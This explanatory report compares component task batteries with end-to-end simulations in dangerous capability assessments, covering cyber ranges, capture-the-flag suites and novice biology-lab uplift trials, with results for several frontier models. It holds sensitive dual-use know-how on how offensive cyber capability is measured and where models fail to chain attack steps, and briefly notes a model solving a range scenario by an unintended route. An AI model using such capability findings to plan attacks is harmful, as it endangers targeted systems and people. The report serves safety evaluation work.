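# End-to-end harm simulations and component task batteries in dangerous capability assessment

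## What are the two ways of testing for a dangerous capability?

A dangerous capability assessment tests whether an AI system could help someone cause severe harm or could cause it on its own. Developers run these assessments on their own models before release, and government institutes and specialist firms run them too. They usually cover cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on such capabilities, defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

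Assessors work from a harmful pathway, the ordered steps that an actor would have to complete to cause a specified harm, because they cannot test for harm on that scale by letting it happen. They also use the pathway to distinguish dangerous skills from merely impressive ones. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno counts a skill as dangerous only if it substantially loosens a constraint on an actor along a plausible route to harm.

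Once an assessor has a pathway, they can divide it into parts and test them. A component task is a self-contained test of one skill or step, and a component battery is a set of these tasks, scored separately or together. The assessor can instead do an end-to-end run, in which the model, alone or working with people, attempts all or a long stretch of the pathway in a simulated or harmless form.

### One intrusion, tested twice

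An attacker wants the customer records of Harrow Freight, an invented haulage company. Security specialists often divide such an intrusion into seven stages. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) adopts these stages from the defence company Lockheed Martin. The attacker learns about the company, prepares a tool, delivers it, uses a weakness to get in, establishes a lasting presence, controls that presence from outside and finally takes the records.

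For a component battery, the assessor writes one or more tasks for each stage. In one task, the model reads a description of Harrow's public systems and picks out those that deserve attention. In another, it receives a small program with a deliberate weakness and has to exploit that weakness to retrieve a hidden string. This is called a capture-the-flag task and is the most common form of cyber component task. In a later task, the model receives an ordinary employee's account and has to identify which other machines it can reach from there. Every task has its own stated goal and starts from a clean position that the assessor prepared. A model that cannot get into the network still attempts the task that starts inside it, so the assessor gets a score for every stage.

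For an end-to-end run, the assessor builds a cyber range, a simulated network in which a model can attempt a multi-step attack. This one is a copy of Harrow's network, with a harmless file in place of the customer records. The assessor starts the model outside the network and tells it to bring back the file. Recovering the file is the endpoint, the observable result that counts as success. It is called a stand-in endpoint because a harmless result replaces the harmful one.

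An end-to-end simulation is a different kind of work from a set of component tasks, even if each stage calls for the same skills. The model has to work out for itself which of forty machines matters. A password it finds in the second hour may open a server in the ninth, provided the model kept a note of it and recognises what it is for. If the model crashes a service it needed, it has to notice and find another way. But if it never gets in, the assessor learns nothing about how it would handle the later stages. Counting the steps completed in each run, as well as the successes, recovers part of that information.

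### From written questions to real software

Tests range from quizzes to full rehearsals, and knowledge questions take the least effort to run. One of the question sets in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, consists of 108 short-answer questions about laboratory protocols. For each question, the model is given a procedure that contains a serious error, along with the failed result, and has to provide the fix. OpenAI had 19 scientists with doctorates answer the same questions and used their 80th-percentile score, 54%, as an "indicative threshold", a level decided in advance that suggests dangerous ability. The model only has to answer the questions, without handling equipment or dealing with the results of its advice.

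Single tasks also require the model to act. In a capture-the-flag task, the model runs commands, sees the results and can try again, and it succeeds by finding a hidden string. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security firm that tests models for developers, describes a suite of 22 such "atomic" challenges in network attack, vulnerability research and the evasion of defences. The model can recover from errors in these tasks, but only within a single, clearly defined problem.

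Multi-stage scenarios also test planning, and each step starts from the result of the last. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* has three nested levels. A task tests one skill. A path follows one branch of an attack tree, a diagram of an attacker's choices and what each requires, so it tests planning and the use of information from much earlier in the attack. A campaign offers several routes and adds friction and uncertainty, including simulated employees who may or may not fall for a deception, so it tests whether the model adapts and recovers. Irregular reports that models commonly do well on individual tasks but fail to put them in sequence or repair their own mistakes. It concludes that task-only tests "underestimate operational risk", but its results seem to suggest the opposite, because a test that hides a failure to connect steps makes a model look more capable than it is. Task-only tests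 would underestimate risk only if a model did better on the whole problem than on its parts.

Full simulated networks add length and clutter. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a range called "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a corporate network that it estimates would take a human 20 hours. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that the institute first adapted public capture-the-flag challenges but found them too simple and unrealistic, and poor at representing defensive monitoring. It planned to give its own ranges varied operating systems, realistic network layouts and defensive tools. Not all of these were in place when AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the ranges had no active defenders, and a model was not penalized for setting off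 alarms. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding defenders who can detect and counter an attack. It also warns that such tests are much more complex and expensive to build, and that their results depend on how good the defenders are.

Ranges are also scarce, because experts have mostly built them by hand. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes a system that uses AI agents to build them by linking single-vulnerability environments into multi-machine networks. It has produced 1,148 validated ranges from 287 distinct attack chains.

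The biological counterpart of a range is a laboratory workflow, in which people carry out a harmless version of a sequence of procedures, with or without advice from a model. Each step uses the physical product of the one before, so if a culture dies, people have nothing to work with in the next step.

In tests on real software, there is no guarantee that a solution exists. In FrontierCyber, another of Irregular's suites, the model gets current commercial software or hardware and a security objective that the assessor can verify, but nobody has planted a flaw for it to find. OpenAI's experts tested GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. They had it attack a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel. They supervised only for safety and validation and were not allowed to contribute ideas of their own.

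These tests vary separately in how realistic they are and how much of the pathway to harm they cover. A test against a real browser is more realistic than any simulated network and may require many steps of reasoning, but it ends when the model's code runs on the target machine. In the Harrow case, that covers getting in, but the attacker would still have to find the customer records and take them out. The browser test is therefore a very hard component task on that pathway. The simulated network covers more of the pathway, with easier obstacles.

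### Why the two designs can give different answers

Suppose that a pathway has ten steps and that a model succeeds at each of them 90% of the time. If the steps were independent, the model would complete all ten in 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%, of its runs. Real steps affect one another, so step scores of 90% could go with any overall success rate from 0% to 90%. The rate would be 90% if one underlying weakness caused every failure, because the failures would all fall in the same runs. It would be 0% if the failures were spread out so that every run failed at exactly one step. Retries can also raise the success rate. If the steps are independent and the model notices each failure and gets one independent retry per step, it passes each step 99% of the time and all ten about 90% of the time. The model may also find a route that the battery left out. But it may do worse than its component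 scores suggest, because it starts each later step from its own flawed work and not from the assessor's clean set-up.

### The decision behind the tests

Assessors run these tests because developers have tied decisions to the results. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has committed to stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", and Critical if its abilities open a new kind of threat. A model can meet each threshold in either of two ways. In the wording below, a zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about, and a hardened target is one with strong protections.

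| Threshold | Condition on whole operations | Condition on vulnerabilities | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" | "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Security controls, safeguards against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use |
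| Critical | With nothing but a broad goal to work from, planning and carrying out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" | Developing "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems, without human intervention | Safeguards during development; a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate ones |

Each threshold has one condition that resembles an end-to-end run and one that resembles a component task, and meeting either is enough. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which designates GPT-6 Astra as the company's first Critical model, repeats the two Critical conditions in nearly the same words. These conditions may not last, since the company was already rewriting the framework in August 2026 as its models approached or reached the levels described in it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety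 rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Under the framework, every covered model first goes through automated "scalable evaluations", which are proxies with indicative thresholds and mostly amount to a component battery. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and may recommend no further action if no score crosses its threshold. If the group wants more evidence on whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, it can ask for "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or hands-on testing of the model by human experts. The final determination is a judgement on all the evidence, because terms like "reasonably hardened" and "many" have no exact cutoff.

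Google DeepMind's nearest equivalent is the framework of Rodriguez and colleagues, which is an evaluation method rather than a policy with thresholds. It addresses the risk that AI will make the hardest stages of an attack easier. Some stages have always demanded scarce skill or months of work, which has kept complex attacks in the hands of well-resourced groups. Rodriguez and colleagues derived seven typical attack chains from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, looked for the most demanding stages in each chain and chose tests for those stages. The analysis covers attacks from end to end, but the tests are 50 separate challenges, meant to estimate how much a model reduces the skill or work each stage requires.

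That logic is common across the industry. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report on members' practice from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes three kinds of assessment. A relative assessment compares a new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe. A bottleneck assessment tests for specific abilities that experts believe stand between an actor and severe harm. A threat simulation has a model, or people using one, work through a substantial part of the scenario. The Forum suggests using them in roughly that order. A model that outperforms its safe predecessors goes on to bottleneck tests, and one that passes the tests for every known bottleneck goes on to simulation. The Forum concedes that the line between bottleneck tests and simulations is not always precise and that developers often run them in parallel. In its view,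 the main advantage of simulation is that it doesn't depend on the experts' list of bottlenecks. If they named the wrong one, a model could fail the test for it and still give an actor real help by another route.

### What a pass or a failure establishes

A score depends on the test set-up as well as the model. Elicitation is the effort that assessors make to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, budget and training. Much of this effort goes into the scaffold and the token budget. The scaffold is the software that gives the model tools, memory and a working loop, and the token budget is the amount of text that the model may read and write in one attempt. The budget can matter a great deal on long tasks. When AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its ranges, Mythos Preview was still making progress at the limit. Underelicitation, which means using a set-up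 too weak to show what the model can do, produces a low score that can make a dangerous model look safe. For this reason, OpenAI tests with its most capable settings, the best scaffolds available and a version of the model that rarely refuses. It still treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's ability.

Many threat scenarios involve a person, and for these assessors want to measure uplift, which is how much more people achieve with an AI system than without it. Suppose 100 novices try to reach the planted file in Harrow's network, half with the model and half with only a search engine. If 15 of the 50 with the model succeed and 5 of the other 50 do, the uplift is 20 percentage points. Assessors can measure uplift on a single component task in the same way. The result depends on the baseline. OpenAI's High threshold for biology uses the tools available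 in 2021, whereas CSIS recommends comparing with whatever the actor already has. That may now include other capable models, which would make the measured uplift smaller. Testing a model alone doesn't measure uplift, because a model that never reaches the file unaided might still help a novice get most of the way there.

Evaluators rule a model in by showing that it has reached a capability threshold, and rule it out by showing that it has not. One sound demonstration can rule a model in, but ruling it out takes more evidence because a failure may come from a poor scaffold, a small budget or an unlucky choice of scenario. Ruling out is harder still under OpenAI's thresholds, which join two conditions with "or", because it takes evidence against both conditions, while evidence for either is enough to rule a model in. A component battery can still rule a model out for a given pathway with few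 resources if the model fails, under strong elicitation, at a step the pathway requires.

Sometimes a model's component and end-to-end results are discordant, meaning they support different conclusions. A model might pass every task in the Harrow battery but never retrieve the file in the end-to-end simulation. Or it might consistently fail a step when tested on that step alone, but regularly retrieve the file by finding a way around it.

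## Do models that pass component cyber tests also complete whole attacks?

Models that pass component cyber tests often fail to complete whole attacks. GPT-5.2-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released in December 2025, is the clearest real counterpart to the model that passes the Harrow battery but never retrieves the file. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), it solved about 80% of Irregular's single tasks in network attack and vulnerability research, but none of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% success on those scenarios. The model before it had averaged 27%, although its single-task scores were not much lower than GPT-6 Astra's.

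### Who has run both kinds of test

Irregular has published the longest series of paired results. Its single tasks, called atomic challenges, cover network attack, vulnerability research and evasion. According to *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the network tasks include mapping a network and dealing with components such as firewalls and file servers. Irregular runs each task several times and averages the results.

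CyScenarioBench tests whole attacks. To write a scenario, Irregular studies real incidents, maps the attackers' decisions and constraints as an attack tree, and builds a new network that presents similar choices. It keeps the scenarios private so that models cannot learn them in training. The networks contain old systems, misconfigurations and monitoring software that reacts to the model's actions. In some scenarios, the model has to extract a password from a recording of a simulated meeting.

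Irregular ran GPT-5.2-Codex in its own scaffold, but its *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.3-Codex, a model from February 2026, used OpenAI's Codex program with a web search tool. Small differences between the two models' results therefore mean little.

OpenAI runs a similar pair of tests. It takes its capture-the-flag tasks from public sources and reports only those of professional difficulty. Even these component tasks each require at least two linked exploitation steps. OpenAI's cyber range had 11 scenarios in December 2025, and a model passed a scenario if it succeeded in at least one of 16 attempts.

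AISI calls its component tasks "narrow" tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* sorts them into four levels, from tasks for technical people with little security knowledge to tasks for experts with more than ten years' experience. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the time a human expert would need for each task, up to 12 hours. In spring 2026, AISI had two ranges for whole attacks. The Last Ones involves a 32-step attack on a network of about 20 machines. Cooling Tower focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment.

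The most open of these tests comes from Fudan University. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI systems on a public benchmark with two tracks. On the web track, a system looks for 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications. On the network track, it starts from an entry point and tries to take over as much as it can of eight simulated company networks. These networks contain 156 machines, including 113 decoys that play no part in the intended attack.

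The table gives the main paired results. Irregular's single-task scores are in the order network attack, vulnerability research, evasion.

| Tester | Model | Component tasks | Whole attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Weaker than GPT-5.2-Codex on capture-the-flag tasks | 9 of 11 range scenarios (81.8%) |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2-Codex | Best capture-the-flag result up to then | 8 of 11 range scenarios (72.7%) |
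| Irregular, via OpenAI | GPT-5.2-Codex | 79%, 80%, 49% | No CyScenarioBench scenario |
| Irregular | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86%, 72%, 53% | No CyScenarioBench scenario |
| Irregular | GPT-5.6 Sol, first report | 98%, 91%, 56% | 28% average success; 7 of 11 scenarios solved at least once |
| Irregular | GPT-5.6 Sol, second report | 94%, 85%, 51% | 27% average success |
| Irregular | GPT-6 Astra | 100%, 100%, 52% | 59% average success; 9 of 10 scenarios solved at least once |
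| AISI | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 73% on expert-level tasks | The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs; Cooling Tower in none |
| AISI | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Mythos Preview: 100% on the six longest tasks | The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs; Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 |
| AISI | GPT-5.5 | 100% on five of the six longest tasks | The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 16.1% of web vulnerabilities | 31.7% of network targets |

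### Strong components and failed attacks

GPT-5.2-Codex could do difficult technical work. In one of Irregular's single tasks, it diagnosed a cryptographic flaw in a custom protocol and wrote a program that recovered the protected text. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of the model calls the contrast between this ability and its scenario results a "composition gap". Irregular saw no sign that the model lacked individual techniques, but found that it could not reliably order and adapt them over a long interaction. GPT-5.3-Codex also failed every scenario. It often identified a plausible way in, but then failed to reason coherently from one stage to the next or to adapt when an early assumption proved wrong.

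Both models did much better on OpenAI's own range, which also tests whole attacks. GPT-5.2-Codex passed eight of the 11 scenarios. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its cyber tests, including the range, and that OpenAI treated it as High in cybersecurity as a precaution.

The difference probably comes from how hard the scenarios are and how each organisation scores them. One success in 16 attempts is a lenient standard. Some of OpenAI's scenarios are also modest. One requires only privilege escalation and basic movement between machines with valid accounts. OpenAI acknowledges that its networks have no active defences and less clutter than real ones, which makes the best route easier to find. CyScenarioBench has more obstacles, including the monitoring software and simulated employees.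 A pass on an end-to-end test therefore means little without a description of the attack the model completed.

Mythos Preview had a more mixed record. In AISI's April tests, it solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks and was the first model to complete The Last Ones, which it did in three of ten runs. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps across all ten runs, so the seven unsuccessful runs must have averaged about 18, more than half of the attack. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

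Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower in April. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so its skill at attacking industrial equipment went largely untested, and AISI did not conclude that it was bad at this. AISI later received a newer checkpoint, a version of the model from later in its development. It completed The Last Ones in six of ten runs and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in three of ten.

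GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model released in April 2026, also showed a large gap. It solved all 22 of Irregular's medium and hard single tasks at least once, but captured only 31.7% of the targets on the AgentCyberRange networks. Liu and colleagues checked for markers that the system had to leave on each machine, so the figure is the share of targets GPT-5.5 captured, not the share of networks it fully took over. The leading systems captured nearly every target in some networks and got no further than the entry point in others.

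On the web track, which is closer to a component test, GPT-5.5 did even worse, finding 16.1% of the vulnerabilities. The web score drops with every vulnerability the model misses, whereas an attacker may need only one to get into a network, so the lower score doesn't mean that the model found whole attacks easier than their parts. A component test that requires more than the attack does can therefore make a model look less dangerous than it is.

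### A newer model that failed where an older one passed

GPT-5.2-Codex achieved the best capture-the-flag result OpenAI had recorded, but OpenAI found that it passed eight range scenarios, one fewer than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model from the previous month. OpenAI attributes the capture-the-flag result partly to compaction, which lets a model keep working coherently after it has filled its context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. Compaction ought to help with long attacks too.

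GPT-5.2-Codex was the first model to solve the Leaked Token scenario, though by a route that OpenAI had not intended. But it failed Financial Capital and HTTPS Oracle, which the older model had passed. In Financial Capital, it had to reuse valid accounts to move through a network and collect credentials from cloud storage. In HTTPS Oracle, it had to discover an encryption weakness by listening to network traffic.

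The older model's overall lead of nine percentage points comes from one scenario, HTTPS Oracle, which the newer model failed. OpenAI had just added HTTPS Oracle to the range along with Printer Queue, which both models passed. Each model passed seven of the nine existing scenarios. Under best-of-16 scoring, one lucky attempt can be enough to pass a scenario.

This is weak evidence that GPT-5.2-Codex was worse at whole attacks in general, but a good reason not to assume that a model with better component scores can do everything its predecessor could. An assessor who skipped the range because the capture-the-flag results had improved would have missed two failures and one new success.

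### Progress that single tasks no longer show

Irregular's later reports describe steady progress on whole attacks. *Assessing GPT-5.4-Thinking Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model completed some CyScenarioBench scenarios but still performed worse in long ones. *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 solved more of the scenarios, at a lower cost per success.

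By then the single tasks could show little further improvement. GPT-5.5 scored 100% in network attack and 92% in vulnerability research. Its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored within two points of it in all three domains, but Irregular found that Sol solved a scenario GPT-5.5 had not.

The contrast became much sharper with GPT-6 Astra. Irregular found that its average score was higher than Sol's in network attack (100% versus 94%), vulnerability research (100% versus 85%) and evasion (52% versus 51%). Its success rate on CyScenarioBench was more than double Sol's, at 59% versus 27%. The gain in network attack is hard to distinguish from noise, because Irregular's two reports on Sol differ by four points in that domain. The gain in vulnerability research is more likely to be real because it exceeds the six-point difference between the reports, but GPT-6 Astra reached the maximum score, so the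 tasks could not measure how far its ability had risen.

Counting the tasks each model solved at least once makes GPT-6 Astra, the stronger model, look weaker than Sol. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 single tasks, while Sol had solved all 22 in Irregular's earlier report. GPT-6 Astra had perfect averages in the other two domains, so the two tasks it never solved must have been in evasion.

AISI found an even larger difference between the same two models on a harder range, Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run and Sol in none (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

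A set of tasks is saturated when scores reach the top of its scale. Even then, harder component tasks, such as those in Irregular's FrontierCyber, can reveal progress. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of FrontierCyber's 226 challenges, and Sol solved 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular estimates the difficulty of each challenge before the runs, but the results do not follow those estimates closely. Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on hard ones than on medium ones. Testing only the challenges that experts expect to be easiest could therefore give a misleading picture of what a model can do.

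At least one FrontierCyber task was also easier than an attack on the same product in ordinary use. GPT-6 Astra found a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine, the part that runs code from web pages, and used it to run its own code. Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, which normally confines such code. A real attacker would need a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

AISI's narrow tasks are also saturated. Six of them would take an expert more than eight hours. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, Mythos Preview solved all six every time and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. Without the limit, GPT-5.5 solved the sixth every time too. On The Last Ones, however, GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of ten runs and the newer Mythos Preview in six, with up to 100 million tokens.

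That difference of three runs could easily be due to chance. The drop from near-perfect success on the narrow tasks to 30% on the range is more striking. The Last Ones would take a human an estimated 20 hours, less than twice as long as AISI's longest narrow task, so length alone probably does not explain the drop. However, AISI cautions that its narrow tasks are too short to show how quickly reliability declines on longer work.

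### What explains the gap?

The simplest explanation is that small failure rates compound, as they did in the ten-step example. If the 32 steps of The Last Ones were independent and equally hard, and the model could not retry, a success rate of 96.3% per step would produce a complete attack in about three of ten runs, and a rate of 98.4% would produce one in about six of ten. An improvement of about two percentage points per step would double the completion rate, but a component battery would need many hundreds of attempts to detect it reliably. These figures are only an illustration, but they show that a large improvement on whole attacks doesn't require a new kind of skill.

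Irregular attributes its early results to models being poor at planning and adaptation. The AgentCyberRange results support this. Liu and colleagues examined failed runs and found that systems spent many steps on machines with no useful weakness, because they were poor at judging which machines mattered. In one network, systems had the skill to take over a company wiki but did not search it systematically for the passwords that led to the next target.

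The benchmark also includes hints that help separate some of these difficulties. On the web track, the first level of hints names the vulnerable pages, and the second adds the type of flaw on each. Most systems improved considerably with the first level and gained less from the second, which suggests they had often failed because they never found the vulnerable page. GPT-5.5's detection rate also fell from 35% for flaws two interactions away from the starting page to 11% for flaws six interactions away.

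On the network track, a map of the machines helped several systems very little. When Liu and colleagues also told GPT-5.5 about specific weaknesses and gave it other concrete clues, its score rose from 31.7% to 46.3%. Some of its failures therefore came from not finding weaknesses. Even with this help, it missed more than half of the targets, so it also had trouble exploiting weaknesses or linking the steps.

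Missing technical skills, such as evasion, may also explain part of the gap. No model in Irregular's published scores exceeded 56% on evasion. Evasion scores stayed between 49% and 56% while success on CyScenarioBench rose from zero to 59%, so better evasion cannot explain that rise. Irregular still considers weak evasion a limit on real attacks, where detection can end an operation.

Better vulnerability research is a more plausible cause. GPT-6 Astra's gains on FrontierCyber show that it got better at finding and exploiting hard flaws at the same time as it began completing more scenarios. It may have completed more scenarios because it planned better, because it could overcome obstacles that had stopped Sol, or both. The single-task scores do not show which explanation is right, because those tasks were already too easy.

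AISI's comparison of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, comes closest to holding component skill constant. In it, models with similar scores on narrow tasks got different distances through a whole attack. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 at all four levels of the narrow tasks, but it got only as far as the older Claude Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones, the whole-attack range. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but fell below the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the range.

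AISI treats this as weaker evidence than its narrow-task results because it has far fewer ranges than tasks. It also made no special effort to elicit the open-weight models' full ability, and it could not tell why the models stopped. For example, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. It may have lacked the technical skill for the next step or been unable to sustain a long plan.

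The test set-up can widen the gap, since a tight budget probably matters most on long tasks. Liu and colleagues stopped each network run after 500 steps or two hours, and acknowledge that longer budgets or better tools might raise the scores. Irregular likewise notes that other scaffolds and elicitation methods might be needed to find the upper limit of GPT-5.2-Codex's ability on scenarios. However, a specialised scaffold may not help. Liu and colleagues tried PentestGPT-V2, an agent designed for authorised security testing, on network cases that every other system had failed, and it failed them too.

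Some failures also reflect inconsistency more than a fixed limit. GPT-5.5 captured 31.7% of the network targets in an average run, but 43.9% in at least one of three runs. In one run, it attacked a service with a standard tool and failed. In another run on the same network, it wrote its own attack and succeeded. With only one of these runs, the conclusion about whether it could take that machine would have depended on which run was used.

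None of these comparisons fully separates poor planning from missing skills, because the component tasks are not steps of the whole attacks. A model can score 100% on Irregular's vulnerability tasks and still meet an unfamiliar kind of flaw in a scenario. A more direct test would take the component tasks from the range itself. AISI could, for example, start GLM-5.2 at step 12 of The Last Ones with all the access and information it should have by then. If the model completed that step, the original stall probably came from how it had handled the earlier steps. If it failed again, it probably lacked the skill for step 12.

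## Do biology test scores predict what novices achieve in a laboratory?

In 2025, biology test scores were a poor guide to what novices achieved in a laboratory. In one study, novices with language models did far better on computer-based tests than novices without them. In another, language models did not increase the share of novices who completed a sequence of laboratory tasks. The cyber results above are for models working alone, but in biology a person usually has to carry out the model's advice, so the result also depends on how much of the model's ability that person can use.

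Two studies published in February 2026 compared novices who had language models and the internet with novices who had only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues) tested them at a computer, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues) tested them in a laboratory. The models were mostly from mid-2025.

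| | Computer-based study | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 57 | 153 |
| Groups | 10 people alternated between conditions; 47 worked in one condition | 77 with models, 76 without, assigned at random |
| Work | Questions and coding tasks from eight benchmarks | Five laboratory tasks |
| Time | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks |
| Main outcome without models | About 5% accuracy | 6.6% completed the core sequence |
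| Main outcome with models | Over 17% accuracy | 5.2% completed the core sequence |
| Ratio, with 95% interval | 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

### Large gains at a computer

Ten participants, with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They alternated between tasks with models and tasks without them, which reduced the effect of differences in ability between people. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and most of them did a single coding or long-form task. Participants working with models could consult several and compare the answers.

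Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate, but accuracy rose from 5% without models to 17% with them, which is only about three and a half times. The figure makes sense as a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Multiplying the odds at 5% by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%. Likewise, the interval from 2.63 to 6.87 corresponds to an accuracy with models of roughly 12% to 27%, and even 12% is more than double the accuracy without models.

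On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virology experiments, novices averaged 0.277 with models and 0.051 without. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, they averaged 0.413 with models and 0.104 without. On both tests, novices with models also outscored experts without them, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The experts scored higher than the novices with models on a molecular biology test.

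Novices without models scored low partly because the tests require them to pick out every correct statement from a list. With four statements, a blind guess would succeed about one time in 16, so they may have done little better than guessing. A large ratio is easier to reach from such a low base.

The exception was a long-form virology task, on which novices scored 0.534 with models and 0.582 without. The task's length may not be the reason models didn't help, because the task was unusual in other ways. Zhang and colleagues gave both groups the published paper it was based on, so nobody needed a model to find it. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help.

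Models working alone often beat the novices who used them. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 0.492 and novices with models scored 0.253. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, the scores were 0.605 and 0.422. So novices failed to get the full benefit of the models' ability even on computer-based tests that involved no lab work. Novices with models beat the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, a general test of hard questions, but a few participants had found its questions posted online, which may explain some of their lead.

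### Few completions in the laboratory

The laboratory trial was much larger than earlier hands-on studies, which had ten participants or fewer. Most participants were undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. They worked without guidance on tasks that together model a viral reverse genetics workflow, which produces a virus from genetic material. They used low-risk substitutes throughout. Hong and colleagues gave them goals but no protocols, and let them try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

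The main outcome was success at all three core tasks. The first was cell culture, and the second required both computer analysis and bench work. Four of the 77 people with access to models completed all three, as did five of the 76 without. The table combines the trial's risk ratios with success rates from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial. A risk ratio above 1 means the group with models succeeded more often.

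| Task | With models | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary handling task | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Second core task | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Third core task | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measurement task | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

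The trial was closer to a component battery done by hand, with an extra score for passing three of its parts, than to an end-to-end run. The staff supplied the materials for each task, so a participant's mistakes in the second task did not spoil the third. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that participants never joined the steps into one workflow and did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. An end-to-end run would probably have produced even fewer completions. The contrast between the two studies is therefore mainly between answering questions and doing physical work, and it provides less evidence about whether people can connect the steps.

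The clearest sign that models helped was in cell culture. If models made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large in their favour about 6% of the time. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% succeeded with models and 63% without, a gap that chance would produce about 2.5% of the time. That is suggestive, but Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without correcting for the number of comparisons. People with models also succeeded about six days earlier on average.

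Participants with language models also got further in tasks that they did not finish. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the group with language models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These 21 results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. A statistical model of how far each person got, fitted separately to each task, gave a probability of between 81% and 96% that language models helped.

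### How much nine completions can show

The trial had only nine completions in total, so two more among people with models would have given that group the higher completion rate, at 7.8% against 6.6% for the internet group. If the internet group's true rate was 6.6%, the interval around the risk ratio allows a true completion rate with models of anywhere from 1.6% to 17%. The trial therefore can't rule out that models more than doubled a novice's chance of finishing, or that they greatly reduced it.

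The trial's results rule out the very large effects that many people expected. The interval for the difference between the groups runs from 9.9 percentage points in favour of the internet to 6.9 points in favour of models. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming a gain of about 22 points, from 18.8% to 40.4%. Four of the 77 people given models completed the sequence. About 17 would have done so if models had multiplied the odds of completing it by 4.16, as they did the odds of a correct answer in the computer-based study. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference between the studies.

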